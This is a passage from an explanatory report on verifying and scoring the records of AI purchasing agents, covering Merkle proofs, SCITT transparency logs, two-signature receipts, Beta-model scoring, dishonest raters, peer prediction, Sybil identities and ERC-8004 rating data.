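AgentLair's log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry breaks the next link. But the operator can hide the change by recalculating every later hash, which takes a computer moments. The chain protects the supplier only if somebody outside the operator's control already holds a later hash to compare. Even then, to check the first of 847 entries against the latest hash, the supplier would have to work through the other 846, which record other companies' business.

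A Merkle tree lets someone check one record without seeing the rest. Suppose the foundry's receipt is number 6 in a batch of eight. The log keeper hashes each receipt to get H1 to H8, then hashes neighbouring pairs, so that H1 and H2 produce H12, H3 and H4 produce H34, and so on. Hashing those four results in pairs produces H1234 and H5678, and hashing these two together produces a single hash, the root. The log keeper signs and publishes the root, which would change if any receipt changed.

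To show that its receipt was in the batch, the foundry sends the supplier the receipt and three hashes: H5, H78 and H1234. The supplier then makes four calculations:

1. Hash receipt 6 to get H6.
2. Hash H5 and H6 together to get H56.
3. Hash H56 and H78 together to get H5678.
4. Hash H1234 and H5678 together to get the root.

If the result matches the published root, this inclusion proof shows that receipt 6 was in the batch exactly as the supplier received it. The supplier needed three hashes and saw none of the other seven receipts. Each doubling of the batch adds one hash, so a batch of 847 receipts needs at most ten and a batch of a million needs twenty.

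Some systems publish the root on a blockchain, which also shows that the receipts existed by a certain date. Zou and colleagues found in an earlier project that relying on a blockchain caused delays, added fees and required all participants to share a ledger. Batching reduces the fees because one transaction can cover thousands of receipts.

### Transparency logs and SCITT

A transparency log is a Merkle tree that gets a new signed root as it grows. If the supplier worries that the log keeper has quietly removed an old entry, it can check a consistency proof, which supplies enough hashes to show that the old tree is unchanged inside the new one. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, gives an example in which six hashes are enough to check a log that has grown from 20 entries to 104.

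A dishonest log keeper might instead keep two versions of the log, one for the foundry and one for the supplier, which engineers call equivocation. Each version can pass every consistency check on its own, so the two companies can discover the fraud only by comparing roots. An outside auditor can compare the roots for them, and publishing a root on a public blockchain gives everyone the same root to check against.

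SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust, is the IETF's general design for such logs. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set it out in June 2026. They had software in mind, such as a vendor's statement that a program passed a security scan, but the format doesn't depend on the subject. The foundry could use it as follows:

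1. The foundry signs a statement that identifies the foundry as issuer and the agent as subject.
2. It sends the statement to a transparency service, which checks the signature and applies its published admission policy.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a SCITT receipt, which contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature on the root.
4. The foundry attaches the SCITT receipt to its statement, and anyone who trusts the service's key can check the two together offline.

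A SCITT receipt therefore proves that a statement is in the log, unlike the foundry's own receipt, which records the deal. To check a SCITT receipt, the supplier calculates the root from the statement and the supplied hashes, then checks the service's signature on that root. Steele and colleagues recommend leaving the root out of the SCITT receipt, because software that already had it might check the signature and skip the calculation.

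The supplier doesn't have to accept any particular service, and the foundry can register the same statement with several. Each service must also log its admission policy, so that an auditor can repeat its checks. This makes it much harder for a service to cheat unnoticed, provided that somebody does the audit.

### Receipts with two signatures

MolTrust (2026) specifies an "Interaction Proof" that identifies two agents, a session, a time and one of four outcomes: completed, partial, disputed or failed. The agent that starts the record signs first. The other agent checks that signature, then signs both the record and the first signature, which shows that it saw the signed version. If the other agent refuses or doesn't answer within a reasonable time (the suggested minimum is five minutes), the first agent may file the record alone.

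MolTrust's reference scoring model gives an agent 0.5 points for each two-sided record and 0.2 for each one-sided record, which only the agent has signed, up to a maximum of 10. An agent could therefore reach the maximum with 20 two-sided records or 50 one-sided ones. The published formula does not include the outcome, so a failed deal apparently earns as many points as a completed one.

The record also contains a hash of a short summary. The specification forbids including amounts or raw transaction data in that summary, which protects confidentiality but means that the foundry couldn't use the record to prove that the price was £8,000 and not £7,500. The record can also miss a late payment, because the two sides might sign "completed" on delivery, weeks before anyone knows that the payment will be late. They can file another record for the same session, but someone has to make the effort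 to do so.

MolTrust's term "Interaction Proof Record" has two meanings. Kroehl uses it for a record with two signatures and an anchor on a blockchain. An earlier version of MolTrust's specification uses it for a record of an agent's output that needs no signature from a counterparty. The June 2026 specification doesn't list the two-sided Interaction Proof among the items to anchor. According to MolTrust's *MolCheck verifier*, some records have no anchor and rely on MolTrust's own signed log. A supplier that receives one of these records should check for itself how many signatures it has and whether it is anchored. Few suppliers will face this problem soon, because the registry has only dozens of agents, according to Kroehl.

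Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, proposes an exchange that suits commerce better. Before the foundry acts, the buyer signs a request that identifies the foundry, states the material terms and expires after a set period. The foundry checks the buyer's identity, tests the request against its own rules, and signs a record of what it did, whether it completed the work or refused it. Each side then signs an acknowledgment of the other's record. An acknowledgment confirms receipt, not agreement, so a buyer with a complaint can sign it and file the complaint as a linked record. In MolTrust's format, both sides sign a single outcome, so if they can't agree even that the deal is "disputed", they end up with a one-sided record.

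If one side lacks the software, Mih allows the other to continue alone but requires it to mark the record as having reduced assurance. The draft is one individual's submission and doesn't yet define data formats, so two companies couldn't build compatible systems from it.

### Authentic records that are false

Birkholz and colleagues write that issuers can make false statements, by accident or on purpose, and that registration proves only who produced them. Two real ratings from February 2026 show how little an integrity check can prove. The rating in Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) gives an agent 100 for "privacy", but its linked file doesn't match the hash on the blockchain. Another rating on Quicknode's site gives an agent 95, and its file matches its hash, but the file praises a payment project's "meticulous attention to detail" without identifying any particular job or transaction.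 The supplier can be confident that nobody has altered the praise but can't find out whether it is deserved.

A signature does make lying riskier, because the buyer can keep a false report that the foundry signed and use it against the foundry later, in court if necessary. Open systems also allow replies. Under ERC-8004, anyone may attach a response to a rating, such as proof of a refund, and in SCITT, another issuer can register a contradictory statement about the same agent. The supplier then knows that the facts are in dispute.

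### Records that are missing

A dishonest operator may be able to mislead the supplier without forging anything, by showing it the 13 good receipts and leaving out the foundry's. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can register some statements and withhold others. They advise rejecting any statement without a SCITT receipt, but this doesn't help with a statement the supplier never sees.

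Numbering an agent's receipts in sequence is the easiest way to reveal missing ones. If the latest receipt is number 887, a supplier that has received 847 receipts knows that 40 are missing. Counterparties have to insist on a number in every receipt, because an operator that numbers only its own log can leave out a session without creating a gap. The operator might also give two customers the same number, or hold back the most recent receipts. Including the hash of the agent's previous receipt in each new one makes duplicate numbers easier to prove once someone compares the two receipts, and a public log can show the latest number. MolTrust identifies its records with random strings, so a missing record leaves no gap.

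The size of a log can serve the same purpose. Steele and colleagues warn that a SCITT receipt may create a privacy risk by revealing how many entries the log held, for example if the log contains only breach notices. That number is also useful to a supplier that wants a complete history.

Another remedy is for counterparties to file their own copies. The agent can't hide the nine days if the foundry has put them in a log that the supplier can search by agent. MolTrust lets either side submit a finished record. This works as long as one party has a reason to file, so it fails if the foundry would rather keep the customer than warn strangers.

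Requiring parties to log before acting is the most demanding remedy and probably the most effective. In Mih's exchange, the foundry doesn't start work until it has a signed request. If the two sides register that request immediately, a record exists before anyone knows whether the deal will go well, and a request with no recorded outcome looks suspicious. Clinical trial registers rely on the same idea. Mih adds that a party that never receives an acknowledgment can register its own record with a timeout mark, as evidence that the other side didn't finish. This evidence is limited because an outsider can't tell whether the other side ignored the message or never received it. A long run of timeouts with different partners would be much more telling than a single one.

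None of these remedies works if both sides agree to lie. The foundry might sign "completed" and leave out the nine days in return for a large new order. The two companies might also leave a disastrous deal unrecorded, or sign receipts for deals that never happened. According to MolTrust's threat model, "bilateral collusion to suppress proofs is undetectable". Requiring proof of payment makes fake deals more expensive, but if the money is later returned to the payer, the conspirators lose only the fees. The supplier needs a record from somebody outside the arrangement, such as the bank or the haulier, and it can only ask for one if it knows the deal exists.

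### Whether the work was good

Suppose the buyer paid late because its agent reported that a tenth of the castings were porous, and the foundry denied it. Perfect records would prove what each side said and when, but not whether the castings were porous. The supplier wants to know whether this buyer withholds money for good reasons, and to find out, someone has to examine the castings.

An examiner can sometimes check digital work by doing it again. Under ERC-8004, an agent's owner or operator asks a validator to check a piece of work and supplies a hash of the inputs and outputs. The validator reruns the job and posts a result from 0 to 100. De Rossi and colleagues allow the validator to be one trusted agent, a committee, or a service that puts down a deposit. This helps with calculations and other work that gives the same answer every time, because a supplier that doubted the validator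 could repeat the job itself. Each validator requires about as much computing as running the job once more. A developer in the *ERC-8004* discussion forum describes an interactive dispute procedure that feeds its results into the standard's registries. In such procedures, the two sides typically keep halving a long calculation until they find the first step on which they differ, so the judge has to run only that step.

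Re-execution is much less decisive for language models' work. The same model may write a different market report each time, so the validator must judge whether both reports are acceptable. Even an exact match shows only that the agent ran the job as described, and the description may have been poor.

The choice of validator and task also matters. In ERC-8004, the side being examined files the request and picks the validator. A critic of an early draft in the *ERC-8004* forum pointed out that an agent could get a validation for an easier task than the one at stake. The obvious remedy is for buyer and seller to agree on the task, the quality standard and the validator before work begins, and to put all three in the signed request. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) ties payment to the evaluator's judgement. The client pays into escrow, the provider submits the work, and only the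 job's evaluator can mark the job as completed. That power makes the evaluator worth bribing, so the provider would want to know who it is.

Nobody can check a casting by rerunning it, but the foundry and the buyer could hire an inspection company to cut a few castings open before shipment, as manufacturers already do. The inspector's report is another signed statement, and how much the supplier should believe it depends partly on who paid for it.

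## Combining reports from many organisations

Suppose all 14 organisations in the older purchasing agent's history have filed honest, signed reports about it. The supplier must base one decision on these reports. Honest reports on the same agent can differ for reasons that have little to do with how the agent behaved, so a simple average may be misleading.

### Why honest reports differ

The organisations may have given the agent different work. *AgentReputation* gives an example of two agents competing to audit the code of a financial service that handles $10 million. The first has completed 500 debugging jobs with a success rate of 92%. The second has completed 50 debugging jobs at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, or about 87% overall. A scorer that pooled all the jobs would choose the first agent for the audit. *AgentReputation* proposes keeping a separate record for each kind of work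 and using only the security audit record to choose the auditor.

Some organisations also check work more strictly than others. In the same example, the 92% came from automated tests and the 85% from human experts, so the lower figure may be more impressive. The framework would rank expert review above automated tests, and automated tests above a scan of the code. It is still unclear how much more weight the stricter checks deserve, and the framework is an untested proposal.

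Even people who saw the same thing may use a scale differently. One customer might give 80 when they have no complaints, while another gives 80 after a serious problem. *Rate This Transaction*, which models a simplified market, finds that the information in ratings depends on whether traders can coordinate on what the ratings mean. A written guide to the scale helps, and so does asking for facts such as "nine days late", which mean the same to everyone.

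Organisations also differ in which failures they could have seen. The foundry sold on credit, but an organisation that insisted on prepayment could not have received a late payment, so its spotless report is no evidence of whether the agent pays on time when given credit.

### The mean, the median and the Beta model

In the earlier example of 13 reports of 90 and one of 10, the mean was 84, but the median, the middle value, is 90. The median is much harder to manipulate. Six of the 14 organisations could report 10 without changing it, although a seventh would lower it to 50 and an eighth to 10. A single false zero in place of a 90 lowers the mean by more than six points. But a true complaint affects the median as little as a false one, so if the agent had cheated one customer in 14, the supplier could not tell from the median.

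The scorer must also decide whether to average over sessions or over organisations. If one customer filed 400 of the 847 session records, it would have nearly half the weight in an average over sessions, but only a fourteenth in an average over organisations.

Neither the mean nor the median reflects the amount of evidence, since two reports of 90 give the same result as 200. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, addressed this with a model that many later systems have borrowed. It treats the agent as having an unknown rate of good conduct and starts by regarding every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each report then shifts the odds. After r good reports and s bad ones, the beta distribution describes what the scorer should believe about the rate, and its average is:

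(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

| Good reports | Bad reports | Share that are good | Beta score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None yet | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 700 | 100 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

To combine reports from several organisations, the scorer adds up the good reports and the bad reports separately. A partly satisfactory deal can count as half a good report and half a bad one, and a large transaction can count for more than a small one. Reports can also count for less as they age. If each new report multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.9, the total never exceeds the equivalent of ten reports, so even an agent with only good reports can't score above 0.92.

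Jøsang and Ismail also discount each report according to the reporter's own reputation. Under their formula, a good report from an organisation with three good reports and no bad ones counts as half a report, and one from an organisation with no reports about it counts for nothing. This can discount accurate reports, because a company that makes poor castings may still describe its customers accurately.

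### How Cairn calculates a score

Cairn, the rating platform from Chard and colleagues, covers agents as well as tools. It uses a Beta model with two additions: ratings fade with time, and the score comes with a measure of confidence. A rating s runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless). Its weight w is normally 1, or 0.5 if the rater only inspected the thing without using it. Cairn keeps two running totals, α for good evidence and β for bad, which both start at 1. The calculation has four steps:

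1. When a rating arrives, shrink the earlier evidence. With a half-life of three days, after t days α becomes 1 + (α − 1) × 2^(−t/3), and β changes in the same way.
2. Add ws to α and w(1 − s) to β.
3. When somebody looks up the score, shrink the evidence again to the present. Then calculate the mean, μ = α / (α + β), and the remaining evidence, n = α + β − 2.
4. Calculate the confidence, c = n / (n + 3), and the score, cμ + (1 − c) × 0.5.

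A new agent has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of zero, so a relying party can distinguish it from an agent with many mediocre ratings. If its first rating is the worst possible, α is 1, β is 2 and μ is 1/3. The confidence is 1/4, so the score is 0.25 × 0.333 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.458. One malicious report therefore lowers the score only slightly, whereas the ordinary Beta model would have lowered it to 0.333. Cairn pulls the score toward 0.5 twice, once through the starting values and once through the confidence term.

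Suppose a new agent gets ten perfect ratings on one day. α rises to 11, μ is 0.917, the confidence is 10/13 and the score is 0.82. If nobody rates the agent for three days, half the evidence fades, μ falls to 0.857, the confidence falls to 5/8 and the score drops to 0.72. The score drops only because there is less recent evidence that the agent is good.

A three-day half-life is reasonable for web tools, which can break overnight, but it suits purchasing agents badly. An agent with one perfect report every week would never score above 0.56, and its confidence would peak at 0.29, just under Cairn's default minimum of 0.30 for a recommendation. Bad ratings also fade too quickly. An agent with ten ratings of zero has a score of 0.18, but its score recovers to 0.48 if it is inactive for twelve days. The supplier would do better to take the individual ratings, which Cairn makes available, and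 apply a half-life of several months.

### What happened when raters lied

Chard and colleagues tested the scorer in a simulation where agents repeatedly chose a peer, used it and rated it. They averaged the results over 100 runs with different random seeds and gave the agents six kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Answers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Always right | Truthful |
| Faulty | Right with a fixed probability | Truthful |
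| Persistent liar | Always wrong | Truthful |
| Slanderer | Always wrong | Zero for everyone |
| Colluder | Right only for its own clique | 1 for the clique, 0 for others |
| Camouflaged | Right at first, then always wrong | Truthful |

The final scores of the faulty agents differed from their true accuracy by only 0.017 on average. That is an excellent result, but it needs a lot of evidence. The simulations used 5 instead of 3 in the confidence term, which strengthens the pull toward 0.5. By that formula, an agent that is right nine times in ten needs about 160 fresh ratings before its score comes within 0.017 of 0.9. Few purchasing agents will have 160 customers in a week. (Cairn also flagged 95% of the camouflaged agents within the simulated period.)

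Slanderers did almost no harm while they were a minority, because honest ratings outweighed theirs. As they approached half of the raters, the scorer began to classify nearly all the honest agents as dishonest. Detection of colluding cliques also fell sharply at about the same point. Good performance with 30% dishonest raters is therefore little indication of how a scorer will perform at 50%, and one party can create a majority by posing as many reporters.

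Filtering out suspicious raters doesn't solve this. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes a filter for the Beta model that repeatedly removes any buyer whose ratings of a seller are too far from the overall result. If most buyers are dishonest, it removes the honest ones. Even with an honest majority, it might remove the foundry if the foundry was the only customer the agent paid late.

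Another approach is to weight raters by their credibility. EigenTrust, which *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reviews, gives members more influence if influential members trust them. It relies on a few members trusted in advance to break up malicious groups. Somebody has to choose those members, which brings back a central authority in a smaller role. Credibility weights may also favour established firms. *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets* (2025) simulated a market for factory data and found that the market was less dominated by a few providers when the scorer combined such weights with features of the Beta model, including limits on the influence of very active reviewers.

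Chard and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well the system caught persistent liars. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged agents that really are liars, with recall, the share of liars that the system flags. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is 1 only if both are perfect and close to 0 if either is close to 0.

The F1 score for detecting liars was 1.00 when agents chose peers at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to the scores. It fell to 0.07 when agents refused to deal with any peer whose score was below 0.5 or whose confidence was below 0.2. If the system made no false accusations, an F1 of 0.07 means that it caught fewer than 4% of the liars. Agents had stopped dealing with the suspected peers, so the system got no new evidence about them.

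Each supplier has good reason to refuse an agent with a poor score, but if they all do, the scores stop improving. A shared system therefore needs some organisations to keep giving doubtful agents small, prepaid orders and to report what happens. Judging by the 0.94 figure, a reduced flow of business seems to be enough.

### When fourteen reporters are one witness

Jøsang and Ismail's method of adding reports assumes that the reports are independent. Suppose all 14 organisations use the same monitoring vendor, whose software marks the agent as well behaved. Cairn would count 14 perfect ratings and give a score of 0.86. If the organisations are only repeating the vendor's judgement, there is really one rating, and the score should be 0.54. If the software instead mistakes irregular working hours for misconduct, 14 bad reports would lower the score to 0.14.

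Partial dependence is almost as damaging. If every pair of n reports has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent reports. With 14 reports and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1.9 independent reports. Adding more reporters hardly helps, because at that correlation the figure can never exceed 2.

Agents are likely to produce more correlated reports than people do. Cairn offers an add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that has a small language model rate each tool call automatically. This makes reporting easy, but thousands of users might then be submitting one model's opinion. Chard and colleagues compared two models as judges of 3,306 comments on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.85, which the researchers treat as reassuring. The correlation could reflect accurate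 ratings or a shared bias, and it isn't enough to tell which. Raters on Cairn also look up an agent's score before using the agent, so earlier opinions may influence later ones.

A scorer can reduce the overcounting of reports that share a source by requiring each organisation to state who or what made the observation. It can then group all reports from one vendor or model and limit the group's total weight. A report based on a bank's payment record and one based on what a foundry's own staff observed are together stronger evidence than ten reports from the same dashboard.

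### Retaliation and inflated ratings

On human marketplaces, reporters who are reluctant to complain are a more common problem than malicious ones. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) studied 700,000 eBay transactions from 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other publicly and each could see the other's rating before leaving their own. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. When both sides left a negative or neutral rating, or later withdrew one, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who answered a negative rating with another typically did so within a day. Buyers evidently understood the risk of retaliation, because when only the buyer complained, the buyer had usually waited for the seller to rate first.

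Economists considered two remedies for retaliatory ratings. Blind feedback would hide each rating until neither side could react to the other's. One-sided feedback would let buyers add ratings that sellers couldn't answer with their own, and eBay adopted a version of this. In laboratory markets, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, found that letting traders withdraw bad ratings after a dispute led them to distort their feedback strategically and made them less trustworthy. A reputation system for agents should probably keep the original complaint and attach the settlement to it.

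Hiding the reporter's name may not prevent retaliation either. *Privacy-Enhanced Reputation-Feedback Methods to Reduce Feedback Extortion in Online Auctions* (2011) points out that anyone who watches a running average can work out each new rating. If an agent's average drops from exactly 90 to a rounded 84 when the fourteenth report arrives, its operator can calculate that the newest reporter gave it less than 13. The paper proposes publishing an average of randomly chosen ratings instead. That protects the foundry, but the supplier can no longer recompute the score exactly.

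Ratings can drift upwards even without retaliation. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, examined an online labour market where employers and workers saw each other's ratings only after both had submitted them. The share of workers with perfect ratings rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The researchers compared the stars with the written comments to see whether the work had improved, and attributed more than half of the rise to laxer standards. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire a worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker four or five stars.

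The market then began to publish the private ratings in batches, so workers couldn't tell who had given which. Those ratings started to rise at once, although the written comments hardly changed. Employers had little retaliation to fear, so Filippas and colleagues conclude that employers gave higher ratings because they didn't want to harm the workers' prospects. As high ratings become normal, a middling rating does more harm, so people become even more reluctant to give one.

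Automated reporters might be less prone to this, because a monitoring program feels no sympathy for an agent. But the foundry still decides whether to share the program's report, and it may not want to risk losing the next order. Honest feedback seems worth some effort to obtain. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that after one anonymous market became more transparent, buyers became more satisfied while sellers left at the same rate, which suggests that the existing sellers behaved better.

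### Paying for honest reports

A scorer could pay organisations for their reports, but it would want to pay only for honest ones, and often it can't check whether they are honest. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced a method for this situation called peer prediction, which scores each report by comparing it with someone else's.

Simply paying reporters to agree would fail. In an example adapted from the paper, half of all agents are reliable. A reliable agent gives 85% of its customers a good experience, and an unreliable agent gives 45% of its customers one. A foundry that has a bad experience should suspect that the agent is unreliable, but the next customer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A foundry that wants to match the next report should therefore lie and report "good".

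Peer prediction instead pays the foundry according to how well its report predicts the next one. If the foundry reports "bad", the scorer calculates a 54% chance that the next report will be good. If the foundry reports "good", the scorer calculates 71%. The payment is the natural logarithm of the probability that the scorer assigned to whatever the next reporter actually said. After a bad experience, the foundry can expect:

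- from an honest report, 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
- from a false report, 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Honest reporting is the better choice, provided that the next reporter is honest too. The scorer can add a constant so that nobody has to pay to take part, and can multiply the payments to make honesty more attractive. The multiplier would have to exceed 7,000 to outweigh a £500 profit from keeping the agent's custom. The payment to a company that honestly reported "good" could then vary by more than £6,000 depending on what one other company reported.

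The method also assumes that an agent's quality is the same for everyone. Miller and colleagues note that sellers who vary their service might break the link between one customer's report and the next. An agent that pays large customers promptly and small ones late would break it, and an honest small customer would then lose money by reporting the late payment. The method also fails if two reporters share a monitoring vendor, because they would be paid for sharing its mistakes. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) point out in *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* that reporters usually observe something more detailed than "good" or "bad", such as a payment nine days late, and have to choose the cutoff between the two. The usual guarantees don't allow for that choice.

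The best-known objection is that honesty is only one of several equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which nobody can do better by changing alone. In the example above, if everybody always reports "good", each reporter gets ln 0.71, or −0.34, whereas honest reporters average about −0.63. Reporters who already dislike complaining would earn more by never doing so. Miller and colleagues suggest making reporters fund one another's payments, so that the group as a whole can't profit from collusion. But then the group can't profit from honesty either, and always reporting "good" saves the work of inspecting the castings.

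In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues repeatedly gave groups of online workers one of two kinds of sweet and asked them to report which kind they had. In one version, players earned an average of $0.91 a round if everyone was honest, but $1.20 or $1.50 if everyone reported the same sweet regardless of what they had. By the end, 46% of the groups had settled on the most profitable false report and about 5% on honesty, which shows that people can learn to game a clever payment rule. In another version, honesty paid $0.50 and uniform reports only $0.15, yet no group settled on honesty. With a flat payment of $0.90, two thirds of the players told the truth throughout. The experiment doesn't show that flat payments would work in commerce, because these players had no reason to lie, unlike a foundry that wants to keep a customer.

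Later work has improved the incentives in the original proposal. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows how to modify the payments for yes-or-no reports so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium, but the scorer must know the underlying probabilities. Kong and Schoenebeck's *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, in a large class of schemes where the scorer lacks that knowledge, honesty can never pay strictly more than an agreement to swap the labels, with everyone reporting "good" for bad and "bad" for good. A scorer could expose that agreement by checking a few cases, but the experiment with sweets suggests that people may not choose honesty even when it pays best.

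Peer prediction may work better where one party controls the whole process. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses it to evaluate and train language models on questions whose answers the evaluators don't know. Among 14 independent companies, someone would have to estimate the probabilities, choose which reports to compare, and make the payments. Miller and colleagues expect few reporters to be able to verify the mathematics themselves and suggest using independent auditors. The supplier would then depend less on the foundry's honesty but would have to put more trust in a central scorer.

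## Fake, discarded and sold identities

Averages, credibility weights and peer prediction all assume that the 14 organisations in the older purchasing agent's history are separate. If the agent's operator secretly controls eight of them, it can outvote the honest ones, and the supplier will still see 14 valid signatures.

Computer scientists call one operator's use of many fake identities a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman with multiple personalities, and call the fake identities Sybils. An operator whose agent has cheated a customer can also discard the agent's identity and return as a newcomer, which researchers call whitewashing. Operators can also sell an identity with a good record to somebody who hasn't earned it. These abuses are possible because a score belongs to an identifier, such as a key or a registry number, while other organisations have to deal with whoever controls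 that identifier.

### Telling identities apart without an authority

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur described two ways a computer on a network could try to tell whether two identities belong to different parties when no authority vouches for them. The computer can test the identities itself or accept the word of identities it already trusts. Douceur proved that both methods fail except under conditions he considered unrealistic.

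A test has to require something that one party can't easily supply twice, such as a minute of a laptop's full computing power. An attacker with one laptop can then pass as only one identity, as long as the computer running the test checks everybody at the same moment. If it checks them one after another, the same laptop can pass any number of times. Even when the tests are simultaneous, an attacker with the power of 100 laptops can pass as 100 parties. Letting accepted identities vouch for newcomers makes the problem worse. If three vouchers are enough, an attacker who gets three fakes through the test can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes.

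Douceur's result concerns systems with no authority, and an authority doesn't have to be a scorer. A scorer that allows one vote per internet domain name relies on the domain registries, and 13 fake reporters would cost perhaps £130 a year in domain fees. A scorer that allows one vote per registered company with a bank account relies on company registers and banks, which makes 13 fakes much harder to create. The supplier can therefore do without a central scorer, but it has to trust somebody to tell reporters apart before it can count them.

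### What newcomers pay

Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied discarded identities in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their mathematical model, players from a large population meet repeatedly in random pairs, and each can cooperate or cheat. Players come and go, everybody makes occasional mistakes, and anyone can freely take a new name. A good deal of cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players until they have earned a record. Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other stable pattern of behaviour produces much more cooperation. If established players treated newcomers well, cheats would keep coming back under new names.

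The dues have to be high enough to deter fraud. Suppose suppliers make every new purchasing agent prepay its first ten orders, which costs its operator £60 an order in interest and lost discounts. An operator that discards an identity must pay this £600 again but loses nothing else, because the new identity will eventually be as good as the old one. It therefore profits from any fraud worth more than £600, and the castings the foundry sold on credit were worth £8,000. The suppliers could raise the dues to £8,000, but honest newcomers would have to pay them too, and many would never start. Or the suppliers could refuse to lend more than £600 to any agent they know only by its record, however good that record is.

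The problem is usually less serious than in this model, where a cheat can lose only its name. The foundry can also sue a company that doesn't pay for its castings, if it can find the company.

Friedman and Resnick discussed alternatives to dues. An entry fee lets participants trust newcomers at once, but it keeps out anyone who expects to earn less than the fee. Another option is to give each participant a single pseudonym that it can never replace. Cheats then can't return under a new name, so newcomers don't need to face dues. An issuer can certify the pseudonym with a blind signature, a cryptographic method of signing a message without seeing it, so even the issuer doesn't know who holds which pseudonym.

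But the issuer must recognise anybody who applies twice, so it is the kind of authority that Douceur thought necessary. For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator, because a company may have good reasons to run thousands of agents. A cheat could then get a new pseudonym by setting up a new company, which costs very little in many countries.

### Rules that treat all identities alike

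In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman represented a reputation system as a graph, with a dot for each participant and an arrow for each opinion that one participant has of another. A scoring rule is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of the arrows and ignores who the participants are. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule can resist fake identities unless it gives everybody the same score.

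In the proof, an operator copies the whole graph using fakes, one for each real participant, with the same arrows between them. The fake that corresponds to the best-rated agent then has the same position in the graph as that agent, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score. The operator needs as many fakes as there are real participants, but if the registry is public, software can read the graph and do the copying.

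An asymmetric rule can resist fakes, for example by starting from particular participants and counting only the trust that flows outward from them. The copied graph then receives no trust, because no arrow leads into it from a trusted starting point. The pre-trusted members in EigenTrust are starting points of this kind. Two suppliers that choose different starting points may correctly calculate different scores for the same agent.

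### ERC-8004 in use

ERC-8004, the open standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, lets anyone create identities at very little cost. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and a few days later on two cheaper blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base. Whoever registers an agent receives a numbered token that represents it. Any blockchain account can then rate the agent, except those of its owner and authorised operators. A rating consists of a number and up to two labels, with an optional link to a file of evidence.

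An owner can get round the ban on rating its own agent by opening another account. In Ethereum's draft of August 2025, customers could rate an agent only if the agent had authorised them. A later draft kept this rule but described it as only a partial defence, since an agent can authorise its own fake customers. The rule might also have helped agents to keep out ratings from customers who were likely to complain. Dropping it was probably right, but a rater no longer needs any connection to the agent.

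For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
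| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters that share a first funder with others | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left unrated without those raters | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The researchers argue that a relying party can use an average rating only if four conditions hold. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, a few dishonest raters must not be able to change the average much, each rating must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it earns. They conclude that the registry meets none of these conditions.

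The ratings certainly don't share a scale. On Base, 764 values were above 100, and 730 of those were labelled as revenue. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, some raters apparently gave up to five stars while others gave marks out of 100. All 2,946 ratings labelled "trade" on Base were zero. A supplier that averaged these numbers would get nonsense, and choosing a single label doesn't always help. If ratings reflected an agent's general quality, one would also expect some agreement between blockchains, but for 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.05. (Some of these agents may do different work on each.)

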